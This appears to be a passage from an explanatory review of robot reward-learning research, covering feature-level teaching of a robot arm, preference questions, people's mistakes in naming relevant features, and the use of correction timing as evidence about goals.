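Twelve people guided a real robot arm in three conditions. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements, the learned reward function's performance improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking. The effects are small, but they suggest that extra teaching can make the reward function worse if the person doesn't know what to concentrate on.

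In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the person chooses between two movements instead of giving the extra demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It is then uncertain mostly about the poorly taught features, so comparing movements that differ in those features gives the highest information gain. The robot also tells the person which feature to look at.

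In simulation, this starting point improved the reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the starting point and the explanation each significantly improved the reward after ten questions, and using both worked better than using either alone. The explanations also reduced the perceived workload. Choosing between movements was much less physically demanding than demonstrating them had been in the earlier study, but overall workload didn't differ significantly.

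Pointing to one feature left one participant unsure how much weight to give it compared with the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward rose at first and then declined as the robot kept asking about that feature, because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the rest. The robot might learn that distance from the laptop matters, but not whether it matters more than keeping the cup upright.

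### What people can't tell the robot

Before their main study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to pick the relevant features for five tasks from a list, without showing them altered versions. None did better than chance. Two included too many features because they couldn't tell how each would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they thought only about the scene in front of them. For "put the object on the blue pan", they marked the target's colour but not its shape, since the target was already a pan.

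Five people are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but an owner could easily make the second one. An owner who is asked at noon whether the lamp matters may say no, and then find the mug in the dark that evening. Showing the owner a picture of the table at night would be a better way to ask, though it would still fail if the owner looked only at the mug.

Wrong answers quickly make questions less useful. If the owner answers the lamp question wrongly one time in five, the question's information gain falls from 0.985 bits to 0.27. Asking again helps only if the mistakes are independent, but an owner who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same answer twice.

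The studies of altered failures and poorly taught features show little about how well people know their own preferences, because the researchers told participants what to care about. At home, the owner might choose coaster 3 out of habit, without ever noticing that it is the only one out of the sun.

The robot also can't ask about a feature it doesn't represent, such as how full the mug is. The entropy covers only the masks on the robot's list, so it can fall to zero while the robot still has the wrong goal. Both methods from Merker and colleagues start from a given list of features. In the study of altered failures, participants could answer that none of the listed features had caused the failure. This answer was sometimes correct, but it doesn't identify the cause.

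A robot can avoid some of these problems by watching when people step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used the moment when a person grabs a moving robot arm as evidence about the goal. This helped their model infer early in the correction where the person wanted the arm to go, but did little to make the inferred requirements more precise. The timing also depends on the person's view of the robot, not only on the task. In earlier work, the researchers found that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent.
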